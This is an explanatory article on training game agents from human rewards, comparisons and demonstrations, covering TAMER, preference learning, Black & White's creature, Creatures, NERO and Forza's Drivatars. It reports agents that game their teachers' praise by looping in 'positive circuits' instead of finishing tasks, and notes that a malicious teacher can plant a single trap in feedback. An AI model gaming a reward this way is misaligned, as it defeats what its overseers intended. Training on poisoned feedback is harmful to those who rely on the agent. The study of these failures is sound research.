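# Training AI agents in games by human reward and imitation: what happens when the teachers are few, unskilled, inconsistent or malicious

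## What is interactive training, and how do teachers differ?

In interactive training, a person teaches a computer program to act by watching it while it is still learning and responding to what it does. The program adjusts its behaviour to those responses. Computer scientists call such a program an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The teacher is the person whose rewards, punishments, comparisons or example play the agent learns from. Researchers also call this person a trainer, labeller or evaluator. Much of the research uses video games, and some commercial games let players train their own characters.

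How well such an agent plays depends heavily on who taught it. Teachers pass on their blind spots and bad habits as well as their knowledge, and a project often has only a few teachers.

### A character looking for food

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For example, an agent might control a character that has to find food on a five-by-five grid. One square holds the food and another is a pit.

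The *state* is the information relevant to the agent's next decision, here the positions of the character, the food and the pit. The *actions* are moving up, down, left and right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can involve chance ("in this corner, go right nine times in ten"). A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action, such as +1 for eating the food, −1 for falling into the pit and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run of the game, from a starting position until the character eats the food or falls into the pit.

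Commercial video games have the same structure on a larger scale. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example. The state is the picture on the screen, or a few successive pictures to show movement. The actions are the player's controls, and the reward is the score. Points come so rarely that the game is among the hardest for an agent that learns only from the score.

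A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, food on the next move counts in full, food on the fourth move counts 0.9³, or about 0.73, and food on the sixth about 0.59, so the short route is worth more than the long one. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with milder discounting, where γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so a character two squares from the food gains nothing by stepping towards it. The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its policy.

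The agent has to explore to learn which states are valuable, so it sometimes makes moves that don't look best. Anyone teaching an untrained agent therefore watches a lot of bad play.

### Rewards from the game and rewards from a person

In the grid game, the +1 is *environment reward*, a number that the game computes by a fixed rule. *Human reward* is a number, positive or negative, that a person gives the agent for its behaviour, perhaps by pressing a key. An agent can learn from both together, and *CueLearner* (2025) notes that access to environment reward reduces the amount of human data an agent needs. An agent can also learn from the person alone. In *TAMER*, an early method of this kind, Knox and Stone (2008) removed environment reward from the task, so behaviour counts as correct only if the human trainer deems it correct.

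People give rewards differently from a scoring rule, partly because they look ahead. A teacher will praise a step towards the food although the character has eaten nothing yet. Knox and Stone's agent therefore maximises only the next human reward, on the assumption that the teacher has already weighed the consequences. The same short-sightedness would severely handicap an agent learning from the +1 alone.

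People also raise their standards as the learner improves, because they judge a move against what it can already do. Turning to face the food may earn praise in the first minute and nothing in the tenth. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same action may receive different feedback at different levels of competence.

People also accept near misses. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) compared 400 judgements that its authors made by hand in a simple navigation task with labels that a program derived from a hand-designed reward. The two disagreed 30% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably noise on both sides, but the authors emphasise paths that ended just outside a target region, which the program rejected and the humans often accepted. These judges knew the task well, so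 unfamiliarity with it can't explain the disagreement.

### Three kinds of lesson

A teacher can reward or punish what the agent does, play the game as an example for it to copy, or watch two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) distinguish feedback that evaluates from feedback that instructs, and absolute feedback from relative feedback. A reward evaluates one piece of behaviour on its own (absolute), a comparison evaluates two against each other (relative), and an example instructs.

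Giving rewards requires the teacher to judge well, often at the speed of the game. Knox and Stone argue that this takes less expertise than demonstrating, since the person only has to watch the behaviour, judge it and send a signal. Teachers can do that even when they can't explain why a move was bad. Zhang and colleagues compare the teacher to a sports coach, who usually can't perform at the athlete's level but still gives helpful comments. However, each signal conveys little. In the grid game, "bad" rules out one move and leaves three others open. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good-or-bad ratings are fast and take little effort, but the agent needs more of them. A teacher can partly address this by indicating how to improve an action without having to name the best one, as in *CueLearner*.

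A demonstration gives the agent an action for every state the teacher passes through, but the teacher has to play well. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the agent learns to predict what the human did in each recorded situation. Learning from old recordings is interactive only if the teacher keeps adding examples while the agent learns. Some tasks can't be taught this way. Knox and Stone mention simulated helicopters, which only an expert can fly, and robots with more moving parts than a simple set of controls can handle.

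Comparison requires the least from a teacher, who only has to tell better from worse. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and showed them pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. The contractors could choose a clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't compare them, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them. Comparison later became the usual way of teaching in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models.

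It is less clear how much effort comparisons save. Zhang and colleagues warn that watching two clips and choosing between them may take more time or thought per answer, even if the agent needs fewer answers. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared workload questionnaires from twelve people who taught a robot arm by comparisons and twelve others who moved the arm by hand. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons, at 3.8 against 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in groups this small. Without physical demand, it shrank to 20.1 against 22.7. Game players demonstrate with a controller, so most of the saving in physical demand, the only clear one, would probably disappear.

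How teachers are asked for feedback also matters. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most participants said a tool for comparing many clips at once was efficient, but one of the best scorers found comparing two clips at a time quicker and less mentally demanding.

### Number, skill, consistency and motive

**Number** means how many people teach and how evenly they share the work. It can be very small. Christiano and colleagues' experiments with real people each needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, which one person could supply in a day. An agent with one teacher can't check that teacher's quirks against anyone else's feedback, but several teachers may give it contradictory signals about the same behaviour. Metz and colleagues distinguish this disagreement from one person's inconsistency. Two members of a household may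 want a robot to put a book on different shelves, and asking each of them again won't resolve the conflict.

**Skill** is ability at whatever the lesson requires, and a teacher's skill at playing can differ from their skill at judging. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which agents that learned from human feedback outplayed their own trainers, but add that a trainer's skill at giving feedback could still limit the result. Skill can also be uneven within one person. Merker and colleagues observe that people can't attend to everything at once, so someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife through a kitchen may keep it well away from the stove but less reliably away from people. In the grid game, a teacher might similarly reward every step towards the food but overlook the pit.

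**Consistency**, written C, is the probability that a teacher's signal about an action is correct. This technical meaning comes from *Policy Shaping*, in which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues designed a method for feedback from non-experts. A flawless teacher has C = 1, a teacher who is guessing has C = 0.5, and a teacher with C below 0.5 is wrong more often than right. Someone with C = 0.8 who comments on fifty moves will get about forty right.

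This differs from the everyday sense of the word, because a teacher who makes the same mistake every time is perfectly predictable but still has a low C wherever that mistake applies. C also doesn't distinguish a slip of the finger from a real misunderstanding, though slips tend to average out over many signals and misunderstandings don't. Nor does it capture a teacher's style. Zhang and colleagues describe research that found some trainers mostly reward good moves and ignore bad ones, others mostly punish, and others hardly respond at all. Silence therefore suggests a move was wrong if the trainer usually rewards, but fine if the trainer usually punishes.

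**Motive** is what the teacher wants the agent to become. Researchers in interactive training mostly assume that the teacher wants the task done well, but a player may want to have a laugh, gain an advantage over other players or break the agent. If human reward is the only standard of correct behaviour, as it is in TAMER, the agent has nothing else to check a lesson against. C is not a reliable way to detect a saboteur either. A teacher who rewards every bad move and punishes every good one has a C of 0, which looks odd, but one who teaches honestly on 49 moves out of 50 and plants a single trap has a C of 0.98.

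### Why researchers use games

One reason to train agents in games is that mistakes are cheaper there. Knox and Stone note that long training wears out a physical robot, and that poor performance during learning can lose serious money in high-stakes settings. A game character can fail ten thousand times for the price of some electricity. Training in games can also be faster. Christiano and colleagues estimate that an Atari agent needs thousands of hours of play to learn a good policy, but a computer can run many copies of a game at once.

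Games also let teachers see bad behaviour. Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated robot movements because a real arm cannot safely make arbitrary movements without a safety filter. With a filter, people see only acceptable behaviour, and a system that learns from examples of acceptable behaviour alone tends to overrate behaviour people would reject.

Christiano and colleagues hid the game's score from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons, and used the score to measure what it had learned. They also replaced the contractors with a program that answered every comparison according to the true score. This simulated teacher makes no errors, but a researcher can add errors at any chosen rate and measure how much they harm the agent's learning, which would be very hard to do cleanly with people.

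The score is a fair check only if the teachers wanted a high score. Christiano and colleagues had no suitable score for some tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, and could judge the result only by watching it. A player who wants a loyal or comical character is in the same position.

### Private and shared agents

Some systems give each player a separate agent to train, while others have all players train the same one. A bad lesson given to a shared agent can affect every player, rather than just the one who taught it.

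A person who teaches a private agent badly is usually the one who has to live with the result. An eccentric lesson may not be a mistake, because, as Knox and Stone observe, the correct policy for an agent that serves people sometimes depends on the particular person's preferences. The owner also sees the agent's behaviour and can try to correct it, though this is harder than it seems. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) remarks that researchers have studied how users can tell whether their feedback improved the agent much less than how agents learn from that feedback.

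Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a shared agent that learned from the rewards of many users in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. One person's lesson can change how such an agent behaves for everyone else. A careless teacher suffers only a small part of the resulting harm, and a hostile one may enjoy it. If users want different things, there may also be no correct policy. But other people's lessons can outweigh a bad one if there are enough of them and they don't all make the same mistake.

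Many arrangements fall in between. A player may train a character alone and then send it into matches against strangers, who have to deal with whatever it learned. A developer may collect recordings from thousands of private agents and train a single new agent on them, so that players help teach a shared agent even if they thought they were teaching only their own character.

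## How have commercial games let players train their characters?

In Black & White, which the British studio Lionhead released in 2001, the player is a god who appears on screen as a floating hand and trains a giant ape, cow or tiger. The creature learns most of its behaviour from the player, who strokes it when it behaves well and slaps it when it behaves badly. With enough training, it can more or less play the game on its own, according to Michael's (2006) blog post *Black & White*. Each player normally trains their own creature, but in one multiplayer mode several players share one.

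Richard Evans designed and implemented the game's AI at Lionhead. A biography from AAAI (2020), an association of AI researchers, lists a Guinness World Record for most intelligent being in a game among the awards he received for it. The techniques were already standard in universities. The creature is a useful example here because its design is simple enough for a reader to work out by hand exactly what a careless slap does to it.

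### How the creature decides what to do

Evans gave the creature three kinds of knowledge, each stored in a different form. *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002), a student paper that draws on Evans's own account of the design, describes them.

Its *beliefs* about individual objects are lists of attributes with values. One list records how strongly things obstruct walking, with 1.0 for a fence, 0.5 for a shallow river and 0.1 for a rock.

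Its *desires*, such as hunger or anger, are perceptrons. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The inputs to hunger might be the time since the last meal and the sight of food. A creature with a large weight on the sight of food will want to eat whenever it sees some, while one with a small weight will wait until it has gone longer without a meal. Training changes the weights, so two players' creatures can differ in how readily they eat.

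Its *opinions* about which kinds of object suit which desire are decision trees. A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a conclusion. In the tree for hunger, the first question might be whether an object is alive, and the next whether it is a person.

When a desire is strong enough, the creature uses its decision tree for that desire to pick the best object it knows about, then looks up in a table what to do with it. It can't plan a sequence of steps. Wexler calls this a drastic omission and attributes it to limited time and processing power.

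The creature in Black & White also learns from its own experience, by checking how well each action satisfied the desire behind it. Eating a fence does little for hunger and tastes horrible, so the creature lowers its opinion of fences as food without the player slapping it. *Morality Play* (Robertson, 2001), a magazine feature from the month of the game's release, also describes the creature remembering which foods satisfied it. A TAMER agent, by contrast, learns only from human reward. A neglected creature in Black & White can still learn to feed itself, but its own experience won't teach it not to eat villagers.

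### Strokes, orders and examples

The creature stored each of its actions with the player's reaction. *Postcard from GDC 2005* (Sánchez-Crespo Dalmau, 2005), a report from a game developers' conference, explains that the creature built its trees from these pairs to predict how the player would react next time. It then did what it expected the player to reward and avoided the rest. Researchers would now call this predictor a very small reward model fitted to a single person.

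Players could also teach by giving orders, sometimes without meaning to. Wexler notes that the creature treats a task as a good one simply because the player told it to do it. If a player repeatedly sends it to attack one type of villager, it may start attacking them unprompted, even if the player only wanted to win a particular battle.

The third method was teaching by example. The player could put the creature on one of three leashes. One made it pay attention to what the player was doing, and the other two encouraged kind or cruel behaviour. To learn from an example, the creature had to infer the purpose of the action as well as observe the movement. If the player pulls up a tree and drops it in the village store, the useful lesson is to supply the village with wood, and a creature that learned only to pull up trees would be a nuisance. Wexler describes the creature keeping a symbolic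 representation of the player, who is its god, learning the player's personality from it and using that to decide what would please. Unlike a slap, an example can lead the creature to infer the wrong purpose, because a player who throws a rock to clear a path looks a lot like a player who throws a rock for fun.

Peter Molyneux, the game's designer, told GameSpot in *Black & White Updated Q&A* shortly before release that a creature learns most between the ages of three and eight, with a year lasting roughly an hour of play, and that it can get set in its ways. Many players are still learning how the game works during those hours. The art director told Robertson that it can also take a lot to pull a creature back from a moral extreme.

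### Nine attacks on towns

Wexler reproduces an example of how feedback becomes an opinion. A creature has attacked nine towns to relieve its anger, and the player has responded to each attack with a stroke (positive) or a slap (negative):

| Attack | Town | Defence | Tribe | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| 2 | Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| 3 | Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |
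| 4 | Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| 5 | Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| 6 | Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| 7 | Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |
| 8 | Enemy | Medium | Aztec | 0.0 |
| 9 | Friendly | Weak | Aztec | −1.0 |

The creature needs a tree that predicts the last column from the three before it. Evans based the method on ID3, an algorithm by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan. ID3 tries each available question, keeps the one whose answers best sort the episodes into groups with similar feedback, and repeats the process inside each group. Evans measured similarity by entropy, "a measure of how disordered the feedbacks are".

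One simple method is to square each episode's distance from its group's average and add up the squares. A total of zero means that every group is uniform. Before any split, the total for the nine episodes is 2.62. Splitting them by defence reduces it only to 2.48, and by tribe to 2.52. The question of whether the town is friendly or an enemy goes at the top because it reduces the total to 0.40. All four attacks on friendly towns earned −1.0, so that group adds nothing to the total.

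The friendly group needs no more questions. Among the five attacks on enemy towns, defence leaves a total of 0.04 and tribe leaves 0.18, so defence comes next. The weakly defended town earned a stroke and both strongly defended towns earned slaps, which settles those two groups. The two towns with medium defences got different results, +0.2 and 0.0, and only tribe tells them apart. If anything above zero counts as approval, the finished tree gives five rules:

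- Never attack a friendly town.
- Attack an enemy town with weak defences.
- Don't attack an enemy town with strong defences.
- Attack an enemy town with medium defences if it is Greek.
- Don't attack an enemy town with medium defences if it is Aztec.

That looks like a sensible summary of what the player wants, but some rules have much more evidence than others. The ban on attacking friendly towns rests on four slaps, all at full strength. The distinction between Greeks and Aztecs rests on one episode for each tribe, and the feedback for the Aztec episode was zero. A player who was looking at another part of the island during that attack would presumably have produced the same score. If the player had stroked the creature even slightly for the Aztec attack, the rules would not have distinguished between the tribes, and the creature would attack any enemy town with medium defences.

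The rule about weak defences comes from a single episode, and the town in that episode was also the only Celtic enemy town in the table. The player may have approved because the town was weak, because it was Celtic, or for a reason the table doesn't include. The algorithm uses defence rather than tribe because defence sorts the other enemy towns better.

The creature can learn different rules from the same teacher, signals and algorithm, depending on how the feedback is scored. If it ignores the strength of each stroke or slap and records only whether the player approved, its decision tree splits first on a town's tribe rather than on whether the town is a friend or enemy. Tribe reduces entropy slightly more, by 0.236 bits against 0.225. None of the attacks on Norse or Aztec towns earned approval, so this creature would never attack either tribe, not even the weakly defended enemy towns that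 the published tree would have it attack.

### Learning from a single signal

A player who slaps a creature expects it to behave differently straight away. Few players would give feedback on one habit hundreds of times, as a researcher's paid trainers might, so the creature had to learn from very little feedback.

A decision tree can do that, but its early rules are crude. After the first attack in the table there is only one episode, so the tree's only rule is that attacking is bad. The second attack differs only in being on an enemy town, and the feedback changed from −1.0 to +0.4, so only ownership can explain the change. From these two signals, the creature can learn that whether an attack is good depends on who owns the town, which is the most important rule in the table.

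That depended on the teacher's luck or skill. If the second attack had been on the Greek enemy town with medium defences, the two episodes would have differed in all three attributes. Any one of these attributes would have separated the episodes perfectly, so the creature would have had no basis for choosing among them. A good teacher therefore gives correct signals and also arranges for the creature to meet cases that differ in one respect at a time. Nothing about stroking or slapping the creature encourages a player to think of doing this.

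PC Gamer's retrospective *Black & White let us be flawed gods in a world* describes a successful example. The journalist slapped their ape for eating the character who provides the creature tutorials, patted it for eating a pig, and slapped it again for eating a villager. Those three signals were enough to distinguish the pig from the two people, and the journalist compares the process to a conversation. The ape later tended crops and put out fires unsupervised, although it still relieved itself in the village grain store.

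### One mistaken slap

Suppose the player makes one error in the nine attacks. In attack 2, the creature attacks the weakly defended enemy town, as the player wants, but the player misreads the scene and slaps the creature. The feedback changes from +0.4 to −0.4.

The tree keeps its shape, because whether a town is friend or enemy is still by far the best first question, and its defence is still the best second one. But the decision for weakly defended enemy towns changes from attack to don't attack. A full-strength slap of −1.0 has the same effect. The creature will now attack only Greek enemy towns with medium defences, because of a single stroke of +0.2. It leaves weakly defended towns alone, even though they are easier targets.

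If the other eight signals are right, this teacher has been correct eight times out of nine, a consistency of 0.89, but the one slip removed one of the creature's two reasons ever to attack. A slip among the friendly towns could have done even more harm. If the player had accidentally stroked the creature after attack 1, on the friendly Celtic town, giving feedback of +0.4, both Celtic towns would have earned the same feedback. Tribe would then have been the best first question, leaving a total of 1.54 against 1.87 for friend-or-enemy, and the creature would attack any Celtic town, friendly or not. The slaps for the other three friendly towns would not prevent this, because the algorithm keeps adding questions until it has separated the odd episode from the rest. Only feedback on a town with the same ownership, defence and tribe can cancel a mistake, and no two towns in the table match on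 all three.

One stroke may not undo a mistaken slap. If the creature attacks the same town again and gets a stroke of +0.4, the two signals average zero, which this tree treats as a reason not to attack. It would take another stroke to restore the rule. A stroke for attacking a different weak town can teach the creature a rule the player never intended. If the next town is Norse and the attack earns +0.2, the creature has one slap and one stroke for attacking weak enemy towns. The tree separates the two by tribe, so the creature learns to attack weak Norse towns and spare weak Celtic ones.

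The player may not get the chance to make those corrections. A creature that has learned not to attack weak towns will stop doing it, so the player can't stroke it for attacking one without first ordering or demonstrating an attack. A mistaken stroke is easier to notice, because the player sees the creature repeat the unwanted behaviour.

### Rewards that taught the wrong lesson

In the cases described so far, the creature could at least match each signal to the right action. This is called credit assignment, and it is a problem for every agent that learns from human reward. Players ran into it soon after the game's release.

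In an April 2001 Slashdot discussion thread, *Talking 'Bout Game AIs*, one player described a creature that was standing around growling, its hunger about to peak. The player fed it and rewarded it, and the game announced that the creature would now eat more when it was *tired*. The player hadn't intended this, and complained that the game didn't make clear exactly what people were rewarding.

This is one person's anecdote, and the player admitted to having no inside knowledge, but the game's design offers a plausible explanation. If the creature was both tired and hungry when it ate, stroking it could have strengthened the link between tiredness and eating instead of the one the player intended, because a stroke doesn't specify which condition should prompt eating. The announcement revealed the error at once; without it, the player would have had to infer the error from the creature's weight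 gain.

Another commenter warned people not to choose the cow. Theirs pulled up a bush and threw it at a villager, so the player slapped it. It then pulled up bushes and threw them at some food and at a tree, and the player slapped it each time. Next it pulled up a bush and ate it. The comment is mostly a joke, but one would expect this behavior if the player was punishing the cow for uprooting bushes and the cow learned from each slap only not to throw them at that target. If so, the player punished the cow consistently and still failed to teach it to leave the bushes alone.

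### Creatures and the slap that fades

Five years earlier, the British company Millennium Interactive had handled single lessons differently in Creatures (1996), a game in which players raise small furry animals that live, breed and die in a simulated world. As in Black & White, the pointer is a hand that strokes or slaps. Two of the company's developers and an academic explain what happens after a stroke or slap in *Creatures*, a technical description of the game (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996).

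Each animal has a neural network of about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections. One large group of neurons recognises situations, and a group of 16 represents the possible actions, such as walking west or activating the object in view. The connections between the two groups record how suitable each action is in each situation. The animal performs whichever action gets the strongest total signal.

Reward and punishment reach those connections through simulated chemistry. The animal has drives, such as hunger and the drive to avoid pain, and each one is a chemical whose level rises and falls. Two reactions do the teaching:

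drive raiser → drive + punishment

drive reducer + drive → reward

Food contains a reducer for hunger. Eating produces reward only when the animal is hungry, because otherwise the reducer has nothing to react with. The animals therefore learn to eat when hungry and not when full, without the player having to explain the difference.

A connection becomes sensitive to reward and punishment when it helps trigger an action, and the sensitivity then fades. A slap that comes a little late can therefore still discourage the action it was meant for. It also discourages anything the animal has done in the meantime, and more strongly, because the sensitivity of those connections has had less time to fade.

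Every connection has a short-term weight, which determines behaviour and reacts strongly to each reward or punishment, and a long-term weight, which changes slowly. After any disturbance, the two weights move towards each other, with the short-term weight moving faster.

In an invented example, a connection that discourages an animal from pushing a button starts with both weights at 0, and a slap raises the short-term weight to 12. At each step, the short-term weight moves halfway toward the long-term weight, and the long-term weight moves a tenth of the way toward the short-term weight. After one step they are 6 and 1.2, and they eventually meet at 2. The animal avoids the button almost completely at first, but keeps only a sixth of its aversion. A few rewards will outweigh what remains if the slap was a mistake, while later punishments will build up the long-term weight if the button is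 dangerous.

Grand and colleagues reasoned that an animal should strongly avoid repeating a bad move straight away, while the temptation is still there, but that a situation may not always be as bad as the first experience suggests. Fading lets the player see a response to one slap without making it a permanent rule. The Black & White tree in the nine-attack example doesn't separate immediate from lasting effects, so a single episode keeps its full force until another contradicts it. But fading also shrinks a correct lesson to a sixth if it is given only once, so the player has to repeat it. Nor does it help when a player makes the same mistake every time, because the long-term weight then settles on the mistake.

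When an animal met a new object, it drew on what it had learned about anything with shared features, so one that had had bad experiences with big things and with green things would be wary of something big and green. Players could also email animals to each other. Grand and colleagues expected the animals to teach each other behaviours and even dialects on arrival, so one player's training could in principle reach strangers' animals.

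It is hard to judge how well any of this worked. Grand and colleagues wrote before the launch and offered no experiments, remarking that sales figures would be their results. They reported that the animals did appear to learn, but warned that observers tend to read human qualities into what they see. The game sold well, with Times Higher Education putting sales at 600,000 copies by the time the sequel appeared.

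### Training by slider and by driving

In NERO, a research game that a team at the University of Texas at Austin released in 2005, the player trains a squad of robot soldiers with sliders instead of a slap. The sliders reward or penalise approaching the enemy, hitting a target, avoiding fire and staying with the group. Each robot has its own neural network. The game scores every robot according to the slider settings and keeps replacing low scorers with altered combinations of the networks that score well, so the squad evolves while the player watches. Players usually start with an easy exercise, such as a stationary enemy, and add walls and gun turrets as the robots improve. They can then send the squad to fight another player's squad.

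Because a program does the scoring, the player can't punish the wrong robot by mistake or get tired and miss something. But players may still find it hard to state what they want. If a player rewards approaching the enemy and forgets about avoiding fire, the program will reliably select robots that charge into gunfire. The player can correct this by watching the squad, noticing the problem and moving a slider. The player's judgement therefore still matters, but it applies to the whole squad's habits instead of to single moves.

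In Microsoft's racing series Forza Motorsport, which also began in 2005, computer-controlled drivers called Drivatars each learn to imitate a particular player, who doesn't have to judge their driving. In the original game, the player drove a set of lessons and the Drivatar learned how that person took different kinds of corner, after which it could race in their place. From Forza Motorsport 5 (2013) onwards, the game collected data from ordinary races and sent the resulting Drivatars to other people's consoles as opponents.

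Players taking a driving lesson know that the car is learning and can drive with care. When the car learns from ordinary races instead, players are probably thinking about winning and may forget that they are also demonstrating how to drive.

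## How does an agent learn from a person's rewards and punishments?

When a player strokes a creature or presses a key, the agent receives a number. The designer has to decide what that number means before the agent can learn from it. A +1 could be a reward to accumulate, a rating of the action the agent has just taken, or a sign that it is doing better than usual. Each interpretation leads to a different learning rule, which requires different things from the teacher.

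### Adding up praise like points

The simplest approach is to train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on human reward instead of the game's score. The agent then maximises its return from the teacher, which can fail badly if finishing the task ends the rewards.

Suppose an agent earns +1 a step for walking in a circle. With a discount factor of 0.9, the circle is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

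The agent does better by never finishing unless the teacher gives more than 10 for reaching the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 100. Without discounting, its value is infinite, so no finite reward for finishing is large enough.

A teacher can easily end up rewarding an agent for walking in circles. In the food game, a teacher might give +1 for every step towards the food and ignore every step away from it. An agent two squares from the food can step forward for +1, step back for nothing, and repeat. With a discount factor of 0.9, this loop earns a total discounted reward of 5.3. If eating also earns +1, stepping forward and then eating earns only 1.9. The teacher could fix this by giving nearly 5 for eating, or about 50 if the discount factor is 0.99. Giving −1 for steps back would also work, but the teacher would have to punish about seven in ten of them.

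Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops "positive circuits" and found that people routinely create them. They studied records of 46 people who trained agents in Tetris or in Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. Over the whole session, 45 gave more praise than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still praised them more than they punished them.

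The researchers then trained reinforcement learning agents to maximise a model of each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' rewards, using various discount factors. All 19 agents performed as badly as possible at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. The agents generally collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. The researchers watched five of the agents trained without discounting, and all five were going round in loops.

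These trainers had taught agents that ignored future reward, so they might have behaved differently with an agent that took it into account. To check, Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, and varied the discount factor from person to person. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, although people teaching agents with high discount factors adapted by punishing more. One teacher, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Of the 42 teachers, 35 had created at least one loop in which the agent received more reward than punishment.

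Making every reward negative would remove the loops, but the agent would then favor any way of ending the episode, including falling into a pit. Knox and Stone instead sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water and let the rewards continue, so finishing no longer cut off future rewards. Teachers then did about equally well at every discount factor below 1.

When the researchers blocked the usual path, the far-sighted agents were also better at finding another way to the water. Of the 19 successful agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 found one, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. A far-sighted agent can learn where the goal is and work out a route the teacher never showed it, while a short-sighted agent learns which way to turn at each corner, so the teacher has to manage every step.

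That benefit may be hard to get in a bigger game. The agent recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, which is impractical with millions of states. When it concentrated these updates on nearby squares instead, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. The researchers suspect that familiar squares had accumulated praise while distant ones still had a value of zero, so the agent kept returning to where it had already been.

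An agent that adds up human rewards therefore needs a teacher whose signals give a sensible total along every route the agent might take, including routes the teacher has never thought of. Few people can do this, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that people generally do poorly when they train agents by giving numerical rewards directly.

### Rating each action

TAMER avoids the loops because it maximises only the next human reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat each signal as a complete verdict on a move, so the agent only has to learn to predict these verdicts and choose the action with the best one. This turns the problem into supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. (Griffith and colleagues' *Policy Shaping* instead treats the signal as a vote on whether the action is right.)

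The agent keeps a model, written Ĥ(s, a), of the reward the teacher would give for action *a* in state *s*. At every time step it does the following:

1. It adds up whatever the teacher has given since the last step and calls the total *h*.
2. If *h* is zero, it leaves the model alone. Otherwise it calculates the error, which is *h* minus the reward the model predicted.
3. It corrects the model by a fraction of the error.
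4. It predicts the teacher's reward for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In Knox and Stone's experiments the model was a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the situation and the action. Each weight changes by

step size × error × value of the feature

Suppose the food is up and to the right of the character, and the square to its right is next to the pit. The model has two features. One is +1 for a move towards the food and −1 for a move away from it, and has a weight of 0.4. The other is 1 for a move that ends next to the pit and 0 for any other move, and has a weight of 0.1 from some earlier lesson. The model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for moving right, 0.4 for moving up, and −0.4 for moving left or down. The character moves right, and the teacher presses the punishment key:

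error = −1 − 0.5 = −1.5

With a step size of 0.2, both weights change by 0.2 × −1.5 × 1 = −0.3. The weight for approaching the food falls to 0.1 and the weight for the pit falls to −0.2. In the same position, the model now predicts 0.1 for moving up and −0.1 for each of the other three moves, including right, so the character would go up.

The teacher objected only to the pit, but the update also reduced the value of approaching food, because the move involved both. Praise for approaching food elsewhere would correct this. If the punishment was accidental, the model has moved only part of the way towards it, from 0.5 to −0.1 rather than to −1. But the character now avoids moving to the right in that position, so the mistake is hard to correct directly, as it was with the creature that stopped attacking weak towns.

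When the teacher gives no feedback, the agent leaves its model unchanged, because the teacher may be distracted or may think the agent is already good enough. If the agent treated silence as a rating of zero, it would gradually unlearn its best moves whenever the teacher stopped giving feedback.

Knox and Stone found that an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward still explores, because the teacher punishes a bad move until some other move looks better. But the agent may never try a good move that the teacher doesn't know about, because the teacher won't think to push the agent towards it.

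### Matching a signal to an action

People take time to react. In Knox and Stone's version of Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so a trainer could respond to each placement before the next. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and by the time a trainer pressed a key, the agent had already taken another action.

TAMER deals with this by spreading each signal over recent actions, according to how likely each was to be the one the teacher meant. The designer chooses a probability distribution *f* for the teacher's delay. If an action began t₂ seconds before the signal and ended t₁ seconds before it, then

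credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose each action lasts 0.15 seconds and the trainer presses the key just as one ends. That action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The one before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the signal, which overlaps the 0.4-second window by 0.1 seconds, so it gets 25% of the credit. The two before that fall entirely within the window and get 37.5% each. The agent blends the features of these actions in the same proportions, predicts one reward for the blend, and corrects its weights as before. Each signal spreads credit over several actions, but over many signals the action the trainer keeps responding to should stand out from its neighbours.

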